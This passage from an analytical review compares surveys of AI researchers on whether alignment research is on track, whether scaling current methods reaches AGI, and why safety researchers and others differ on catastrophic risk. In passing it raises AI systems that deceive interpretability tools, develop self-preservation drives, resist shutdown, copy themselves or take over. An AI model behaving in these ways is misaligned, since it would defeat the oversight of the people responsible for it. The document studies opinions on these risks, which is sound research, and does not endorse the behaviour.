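| Iterated distillation and amplification (weaker systems help train stronger ones) | 4.00 | 3.22 |

A respondent with these opinions could recommend a long list of projects and still think that the central problem was moving too slowly.

Five of McLean's participants emphasised thorough safety testing, which could help both companies that test their models voluntarily and governments that enforce rules. Better tests could reduce the risk without solving alignment, but only if developers hold back models that fail, and neither survey covered whether they would.

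Both surveys suggest gaps in the coverage of alignment research. Respondents to the later one proposed 16 further research directions, even though its list already had 105 areas and the team had consulted about 15 experts in drawing it up. These proposals came from people AE Studio did not recruit, so they lend some independent support to its finding about gaps, but they do not show that the missing directions are better than the existing ones.

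### The nearest repeat in 2026

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, ran the closest later poll in 2026. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that 14 researchers and writers answered privately, and then EA Forum users cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements.

Only one statement addressed whether research was on track, and it concerned s-risks, the danger that AI will lead to suffering on an enormous scale. Three of 73 voters agreed, and the panel leaned towards disagreement. The answers are not comparable with AE Studio's, because few alignment researchers work on s-risks. CaML warns that its panel was probably more interested in s-risks and animal welfare than the field as a whole.

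Another statement was that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. Eighty-four percent of forum voters agreed. The panel was almost evenly balanced, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5 and a standard deviation of 2.6. One panellist thought deception would succeed only if developers trained models under strong pressure to evade the tools, or gave them a large say in training their successors. Someone who agrees with the statement may still value the tools for other purposes or want to improve them to detect deception.

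In *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, CaML told voters to read claims about the future as covering roughly the next two years unless a statement indicated otherwise. A commenter objected that their own answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how the terms were defined. CaML agreed that more precise questions would be better but worried that they would put people off.

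Researchers may have changed their minds since 2024 about whether alignment research is on track, but these polls cannot show whether they have become more or less optimistic. Transformer reports that fewer of them now expect to have only one chance to get alignment right, and that many build "model organisms", small test cases for studying misalignment safely. Others remain dissatisfied with how the field divides its effort, and this disagreement partly motivated the 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*.

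## Whether current methods are enough: the scaling question from 2022 to 2026

Alignment researchers who expect today's methods to lead to AGI have good reason to concentrate on today's models. However, 76 percent of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Similarly, only 17 percent of respondents to the 2022 survey of NLP researchers thought existing techniques would be enough for every important problem in their field. But the two surveys covered different groups and different goals, and developers have changed their methods a great deal since 2022.

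### The AAAI survey

AAAI ran the survey for a report on the future of AI research. Francesca Rossi, its president at the time, chose 24 experienced researchers, who worked on 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Rossi also wanted the opinion of the entire AAAI community, so the society's staff prepared and distributed a questionnaire, which 475 people answered. Sixty-seven percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America. Rossi's introduction does not include the number of people invited, so readers cannot calculate a response rate from it.

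The 76 percent figure may be based on far fewer than 475 answers, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in a physical environment). The percentages in the chapter on AI agents, such as 29.34 and 68.86, are consistent with 167 respondents. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, that would be about 150 to 260 people.

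Even a random sample of 150 answers would have a margin of error of only about seven points, so the small sample alone could not have produced such a large majority. Self-selection is a bigger worry, since people with strong opinions about AGI were probably more likely to choose that topic. The chapter on embodied AI includes the same warning about its own results.

Other answers suggest what the doubters thought was missing. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought that symbolic (rule-based) techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level. About a quarter put the minimum at 75 percent or more. Yet only 23.7 percent thought that a process had to use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning at all. In addition, 77 percent of respondents called new kinds of neural network important for making AI trustworthy. Respondents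 could therefore doubt current approaches because they favored older ideas or because they expected new ones.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, prefer this kind of survey to those that ask researchers for forecasts, because AAAI asked scientists to reflect on their own field. That description fits another AAAI result: 77 percent of respondents would put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. It fits the scaling question less well, because respondents had to judge how likely a future event was.

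The press often narrowed the result to language models. Fortune (2025) presented it as support for Yann LeCun's view that scaling up large language models will not lead to human-level AI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* refers to language models in the headline but to "current artificial intelligence approaches" in the text. The narrower claim follows from the result, since anyone who doubts that all current approaches together will produce AGI should also doubt that language models, which are one of them, will do it alone. But it understates the doubt, which extended to every other method in use.

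### Why the two results are not a trend

| | NLP survey, 2022 | AAAI survey, published 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 327 people who had recently published at NLP conferences | Up to 475 people from across AI, including students |
| Methods | "Established existing techniques", scaled up | "Current AI approaches", scaled up |
| Goal | Practically solving any important NLP problem | AGI |
| Resources | Computing power and data that could exist this century | No limit given in the reported result |
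| Result | 17% agreed, 83% disagreed | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |

The share of respondents expressing doubts about scaling was 83 percent in the earlier survey and 76 percent in AAAI's, less than three years later. Because of these differences between the surveys, the drop does not show whether anyone became more confident in scaling. That is true even if AAAI's figure rests on all 475 respondents, which would make the drop slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

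Which of the two goals is harder depends on what AGI means. If it means a machine that can do anything a person can, including physical work, it is much harder than good translation or question answering. If it means a system that can do most office work, it may be easier than solving every important problem in NLP, since a single unsolved problem would make the 2022 statement false. A researcher could therefore have consistently agreed with the NLP statement and doubted the AAAI one, or the reverse.

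The answer scales differ too. Michael and colleagues left out everyone who declined to take a side, so their two percentages add up to 100. The 24 percent of AAAI's respondents who did not choose "unlikely" or "very unlikely" may include undecided people.

A more serious problem is that "existing" and "current" mean whatever methods are in use when someone reads the question. Suppose a researcher rejected the NLP statement in 2022 because they thought language models needed a way to learn step-by-step reasoning. By the time AAAI's panel was at work, developers had found one and released the first reasoning models. The same researcher could have told AAAI that current approaches would probably lead to AGI without changing any of their views.

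Repeating the 2022 question word for word would not solve this problem, because NLP researchers answering it in 2026 would be judging different techniques. Their answers could change even if their views about the 2022 techniques had not. A fair repeat would ask separately about the methods available in 2022 and in 2026.

### What has made language models better

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. In post-training, they then show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successes such as solving a problem correctly. Finally, they connect it to a harness, software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks as an agent. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), pretraining gives a model its knowledge, post-training lets it get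 at that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge.

In 2022, scaling up a language model mostly meant pretraining a larger network on more text. How much of the later progress came from this stage is therefore central to judging the 2022 answers. OpenAI's chief scientist published some of the necessary data in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reports a measure called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, for OpenAI's models. To calculate it, researchers take text the model has not seen and look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent would score

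−ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69.

Lower scores are better. The table gives OpenAI's scores, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the constant probability that would produce each one.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
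| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

The improvement was very uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The gap of 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics would take almost seven years to close at the earlier rate and about one year at the later one.

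Yet OpenAI's models improved greatly during the slow period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss, though they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on capability to GPT-4o's 127, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

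Models whose weights anyone can download provide similar evidence. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared the overall progress of open-weight reasoning models with the progress of models that had the same pretraining loss. Models with the same pretraining loss improved 52 percent as fast (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75). So if the best open models gained ten points on a capability index, about five would have come without any improvement in pretraining loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' unreleased models.

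### More computing power, better data or new ideas

Loss can fall because developers use more computing power, better data or better training methods, so the fall in 2026 does not by itself show that scale was responsible. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) attributes it to a mixture of computing power and new research. gw suggests that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. gw treats this as the default explanation, not an established fact.

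Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate two of these causes experimentally. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements to the models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the gain from data came from better ways of extracting and filtering text. Whether this counts as scaling is debatable, since the 2022 statement was about more data and computing power, and a cleaner collection of text can be smaller than the one it replaces.

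The experiment may also understate the importance of new methods. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many innovations help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one design improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. When a method works only at scale, there is no correct way to divide the credit between the method and the scale.

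Reasoning models raise the same difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities began to improve faster when these models appeared. Developers were making several changes at the time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more computing power for each answer. Two of these are new uses of scale. One of Epoch's four measures, based on a test that gave models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. If so, the new methods brought large gains where developers applied them and smaller gains elsewhere.

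The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist adds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger asks whether Anthropic sped up because it made the same change in method later. That would fit the idea that a particular technique caused both speed-ups, since both companies had been spending heavily on computing power all along.

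The loss figures have weaknesses. OpenAI measured them on its own code, and Mowshowitz reports that the company admits the sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would distort the comparison unless the company corrected for it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Ivanov's result is more reliable in one respect, because it barely changed when loss was calculated on web pages instead of code.

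### What counted as an existing technique in 2022

Whether the 83 percent who rejected the scaling statement were right depends largely on how to classify reinforcement learning, tools and agents. Reinforcement learning was decades old in 2022, and developers had already used it to make language models follow instructions. Someone who counts it as an existing technique can say that companies got models that solve hard mathematics problems by applying far more computing power to it. This is close to what Sutton's Bitter Lesson would lead people to expect.

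The opposing argument relies on the word "established". In 2022 nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could teach a language model to reason at length and check its own work. Researchers had to discover how, and the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 suggests that the discovery added abilities that pretraining of the same quality had not. On this reading, the majority in 2022 correctly expected that developers would need more than established methods.

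Systems of cooperating agents were an old idea in 2022 but not an established technique, and no language model could yet manage many agents well on long tasks. The AAAI report traces research on these systems to the late 1980s and early 1990s. By about 2015 the field had a large body of theory but few applications. In AAAI's survey, 51.5 percent of those who answered thought that using language models in multi-agent systems was essential for sustainable AI. In November 2026 Willison (2026) quoted a review by Theo Browne in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra managed many subordinate agents quite well on long tasks.

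Pachocki's position gives some support to each side. He argues that the varied methods developers use are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. If he is right, reinforcement learning and tools bring out abilities that pretraining has already produced, and the most important ingredient is scale, as its enthusiasts believed in 2022. But the 2022 statement was about solving practical problems, and an ability that nobody can use without a new method does not solve them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives post-training a larger role, describing it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so even senior scientists at the leading companies describe the roles of pretraining and post-training differently.

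No experiment can settle the strictest version of the claim, that a 2022 system would be enough if it were vastly larger. Developers stopped building such systems when they found better methods, and nobody is likely to spend this century's computing power on an outdated technique.

### What has become of the 2022 disputes

Results have largely shown that a system does not need built-in linguistic theory to do demanding intellectual work. Half of the NLP respondents had thought some important problems would require it. None of the stages that Pachocki and Raschka describe involves giving a model a grammar or a diagram of sentence structure. The model learns by predicting tokens, and OpenAI's models have gone on to do groundbreaking mathematics. They may well develop something like a grammar internally, but if so, they learn it from the data. Defenders of linguistic structure can still point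 out that the survey statement would be true if just one important problem required linguistic theory, perhaps in a language with very little written text. However, this is a much weaker claim than most people would have taken from the survey.

The case against symbolic methods is less complete. Language models can use calculators, databases and formal reasoning programs, all of which follow explicit rules. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the symbolic share of reasoning, so a respondent who told AAAI that human-level reasoning would be at least half symbolic could count these tools towards that share, while a critic could reply that a learned model decides when to use them.

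The 2022 argument over whether scaling is enough has mostly dissolved because the meaning of "scaling" has broadened. The word used to suggest bigger networks and more text, but it now also covers reinforcement learning and the computing power a model uses while it answers. People who expected scale to succeed and people who expected new methods to be necessary can therefore both cite o3 as evidence for their side without getting any facts wrong. They could revive the dispute by naming a technique and a goal, for example by asking whether larger pretraining runs alone would make a model reliable enough to work unsupervised.

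The question about language understanding is different because researchers still disagree about what would count as an answer. Those who judge understanding by performance have far more evidence that models understand language than they had in 2022, but better mathematical performance is no reason for those who think understanding requires bodily experience to change their minds. The statement was also about models trained only on text, while many leading models since GPT-4o were trained on images and sound too.

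AAAI's question, whether today's methods can reach AGI, also remains open. Browne's review gives an example of how uneven the best models are. He asked GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for a video game, and after two hours it stopped work to ask him which of two obscurely named video files one of its own subordinate agents should use. Better training might soon remove such faults, but that would do less to persuade researchers who think intelligence depends on having a body. Three quarters of those who answered AAAI's questions on embodied AI considered embodiment important for the future of AI research, and the chapter's contributors argue that an agent cannot learn how to act in the world from text or video alone. A researcher who holds that view and takes AGI to include physical skill could accept every result in mathematics and still answer "very unlikely" to AAAI's question.

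## Where safety researchers and other AI researchers part on risk

Most AI researchers think catastrophic risks deserve attention, but safety researchers worry about them much more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared the groups and suggested that the less worried researchers may know less about AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The same answers could also arise because worried people are more likely to study safety, or because some researchers know the arguments well and reject them.

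### How Field compared the groups

Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 of them (about 10 percent) responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Two thirds of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

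Respondents first rated how well they knew eight concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four were from machine learning and four from AI safety:

- The alignment problem.
- Scalable oversight: ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people.
- Instrumental convergence: the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation.
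- Coherent extrapolated volition: the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

Respondents then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 interviews with AI experts, then reworded the nine most common as the statements. In the survey, AGI meant AI systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

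Each respondent then read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. One, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was about the fear that AI will be misaligned. Another was Bill Joy's warning about other dangerous technologies, and a third came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, did not mention AGI or extinction and served as the comparison.

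The table gives the answers from before the reading. The last three columns are average ratings.

| Statement, shortened | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
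| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
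| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers and academics differed most on whether people exaggerate the risks of AI and whether people can always turn off a misbehaving system. Safety researchers firmly rejected both statements, while academics' average answers were close to 3, the midpoint of the scale.

Safety researchers were also more inclined to believe that existing paradigms can produce AGI. Academics tended to doubt it, as did most respondents to the AAAI survey. The two groups differed by only about a third of a point on self-preservation. That gap means little, because the averages for safety researchers are consistent with only seven people answering.

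Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned, so concern extends well beyond the safety field. But 43 percent thought the risks were overstated, so at least 20 percent agreed with both statements. They may have thought that the danger was real but the warnings were exaggerated. Agreement that researchers should be concerned also doesn't show how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was.

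### Tools and agents

Field describes two worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" expect future systems to have no goals of their own and think people can turn them off. They consider catastrophic risks overstated and tend to want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The second group is also more likely to work in safety and to know its vocabulary.

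Field based these clusters on correlations between answers. The diagram of the clusters covers the five statements with the strongest correlations, along with respondents' preferred date for AGI, and links two items only if their correlation is at least 0.25. The correlations are good evidence that these opinions tend to go together, but they do not show that respondents fall into two groups. The same correlations would appear if respondents were spread evenly from unconcerned to very concerned. The NLP survey also found related opinions, but not two distinct camps.

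The group averages fit the two labels only loosely. Safety researchers and academics differed by about half a point on whether future AIs will be mere tools, but by more than a point and a half on whether people can always turn them off. A researcher can expect AI systems to have goals and still believe people will keep control of them.

### What the 3 percent figure counts

O'Donovan and colleagues report that only 3 percent of AI researchers prioritise existential risks, which seems hard to reconcile with Field's 77 percent. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently published papers on AI and related subjects, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. The 3 percent figure comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

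The category "existential risk" applied to 3.4 percent of answers. Separate categories covered related worries: alignment and control (4.0 percent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Because an answer could be in several categories, the four together account for between 4 and about 10 percent of answers. Even the most common worry, malicious use, appeared in only 10.6 percent, and that category may include some people who fear a catastrophe caused by terrorists or armies.

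The 3 percent is the share who named existential risk as their greatest worry, and a much larger share take it seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. A researcher who gives a 5 percent chance of extinction in the distant future could easily name misinformation as the bigger worry today.

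O'Donovan and colleagues argue that probability questions like these hide the diversity of researchers' concerns. The answers to their open question show that diversity, and that existential risk is not what most AI researchers worry about first. But they cannot show how many would agree with safety researchers if asked about the risk directly.

About 5 percent of respondents who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Some of the difference between safety researchers and others may therefore come from different expectations about how far AI will advance.

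### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Many of Field's respondents did not know AI safety terms. Sixty-three percent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. Field's abstract overstates this unfamiliarity by reporting that only 21 percent had heard of the concept. That figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

Asking whether researchers know a term is an imperfect way to measure their exposure to the idea. Forty-three percent of respondents also said they had never heard of empirical risk minimization or had only heard of it, though many of them must use it whenever they train a model. It means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Similarly, 51 percent expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, so at least 14 percent of respondents held this view while knowing little or nothing about the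 term "instrumental convergence".

Respondents who knew the safety terms tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent thought that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

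Safety researchers could have produced much of the −0.23 by themselves, because they know the term and reject the statement. Suppose that they make up 9 percent of respondents and score 1.7 points lower than everyone else on the statement, as Field's results suggest. Suppose also that they score 2 points higher on familiarity, and that the standard deviations are 1.3 for familiarity and 1.2 for the statement. Even if familiarity made no difference among other researchers, the overall correlation would be

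0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × (−1.7) / (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ −0.18.

The two familiarity figures are guesses, but they show how easily a small group can create such a result. The gap on turning AIs off would probably shrink less if the safety researchers were excluded. If all seven of them knew scalable oversight, excluding them would raise the 15 percent only to a little over 20 percent.

Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. The correlation fits this, but it would also appear if worried people read more about safety. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher probabilities, which could be explained in the same two ways. Neither survey recorded what respondents had believed before they encountered the arguments. Most of the existential-risk researchers polled in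 2020 had come to think the classic superintelligence scenario less likely since entering the field, so learning more does not always make people more worried about a particular danger.

Randomly assigning the readings gave a better test because it did not depend on who had chosen to study safety. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by a statistically significant amount. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing of the four, but it did not clearly change their minds more than the *WIRED* article did.

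Field takes this as support for the idea of robust worldviews, but the evidence is too weak to support that. Respondents spent less than five minutes on the text, and only 87 reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. Several readers also gave reasons for not being persuaded. One objected to extrapolating from a graph as though trends continue forever, which is a criticism of the argument rather than a sign of ignorance.

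A longer introduction did change minds at a public event. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled people at a Harvard talk by Soares, the president of MIRI, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The talk, a conversation that included counterarguments, and audience questions together lasted about an hour. Respondents estimated the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

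| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

This suggests that the arguments can raise concern among newcomers, as Field would expect. However, there was no comparison group, and some people may have given higher numbers because they had just heard a speaker argue for them. People who attend a lecture with that title may also already be worried, so their answers are weak evidence about AI researchers. But familiarity had no significant relationship with the estimates people gave before the talk, which doesn't support the idea that people who know little about the subject are always less concerned.

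Some sceptics are well informed, so unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers are unconcerned, but not why all of them are. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, notes that Etzioni, a prominent sceptic, was an early leader in AI safety. Alex Turner, who dismissed the fears behind calls for a pause, is an alignment researcher. In Field's survey, 29 percent of those who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well expected future AIs to be tools without their own goals.

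### Eight weeks of argument

If sceptics mainly lacked information, a long discussion with well-informed opponents should shift their views. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

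The institute recruited 22 people. The 11 "concerned" participants, who included AI safety researchers, were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or found through a wider search. The 11 "sceptics" had each put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, and only two were specialists. The project therefore tested whether informed people can keep disagreeing, but did not directly test the gap between safety researchers and other AI researchers. In the earlier tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction at 3 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster.

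Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The two groups argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls every two weeks. In the calls, each participant had to summarise the other's view.

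All 22 estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no economic output. This strict definition excludes a future in which a large population survives but loses control to AI.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
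|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk, as GPT-4 had just come out and regulators were starting to react. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not count as one. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

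Small shifts are common in projects of this kind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none and about 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Beliefs about AI risk may therefore not be unusually resistant to argument.

The two groups seemed to understand each other. In a final survey, both listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists were similar. For example, both said the sceptics think that killing everyone is very hard and that the case for extinction is mostly theoretical. Rosenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that misunderstanding was the main problem, though they allow that a deeper kind of understanding might take longer. This is strong evidence against Field's explanation as a general account of scepticism,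 but it doesn't show how many sceptical AI researchers are as well informed as these participants.

### What they still disagreed about

The groups largely agreed that powerful AI is likely. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed about what would follow. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

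The sceptics expected that important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society would adopt the technology slowly or choose not to use it widely. Some thought AI would remain more like a tool than an agent, as in Field's first cluster. Others expected agents that people or other AI systems would keep under control. They accepted that an AI could develop dangerous goals but saw no strong reason to expect it, while the concerned group thought a sufficiently advanced system would be very likely to develop them.

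The concerned group gave a median probability of 32 percent that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1 percent. Whether a few people would survive in remote places was therefore only a small part of the dispute.

The answers were closer when the question covered a thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population or very low human well-being.

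| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| No such outcome in 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

These are medians for separate questions, so the columns do not add up to 100. Based on these medians, part of the disagreement seems to be about timing, though nobody has shown that people can forecast technology even a few decades ahead, let alone a thousand years.

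Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. The question expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should reduce the difference between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average.

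The effect is so small partly because a consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1 percent can therefore give at most a 10 percent chance of ending up at 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is 0.1 percent. Progress in many AI capabilities also turned out to be a weak crux. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. AI systems reached that level in 2025, but someone who accepts that AI will become very capable and doubts that it will become hostile has little reason to change their estimate of the risk.

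More fundamentally, the two sides disagreed about which outcome needed explaining. Many sceptics thought extinction would require a long chain of events to all go wrong. If there were five steps, each with a 25 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of extinction would be 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 percent. Several concerned participants thought survival required a chain of successes. If there were four safeguards, each with a 95 percent chance of holding, the chance that at least one fails would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. These numbers are invented, but the results almost exactly match the two groups' medians, and neither set of steps looks unreasonable by itself.

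Readers drew different lessons from this in the discussion under *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. One noted that the sceptics' summary of the concerned side left out the chain of necessary successes, so the sceptics may have missed an argument that mattered a lot to their opponents. Another thought that concerned people rely on theory because they are predicting a break with history, while sceptics can point to the past. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records strongly suggests it is too weak. That is a fair challenge, but those records come mostly from political questions that were settled within two years.

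*Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk on a podcast, divides the disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In the collaboration, the moral disagreement seems to have been small. One sceptic considered a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying "too damn high" and thought it called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. The factual and causal disagreements were much larger, and neither group gave much weight to the other's judgement. The median sceptic would have learned most from superforecasters becoming more worried, and nothing from alignment researchers changing their minds.

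## Risk estimates among safety leaders in 2026, compared with 2021

People who lead work on AI safety also disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, polled the people due to attend. Fifty-nine respondents let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25 percent, compared with a median of 30 percent for the second question in Bensinger's 2021 poll. The questions and respondents differed too much between the two polls to establish whether the slightly lower figure reflects a drop in concern.

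### From 5 to 95 percent

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a mean estimate of 34 percent, with a standard deviation of 24 points. The middle half of the answers fell between 14 and 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but a second cluster fell at 50 percent and above, including nine people who answered 70 percent or more.

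The organisers did not publish how many people attended or how many withheld consent, so outsiders can't calculate a response rate. They acknowledge that leaving out those who withheld consent introduces bias beyond that from the choice of guests.

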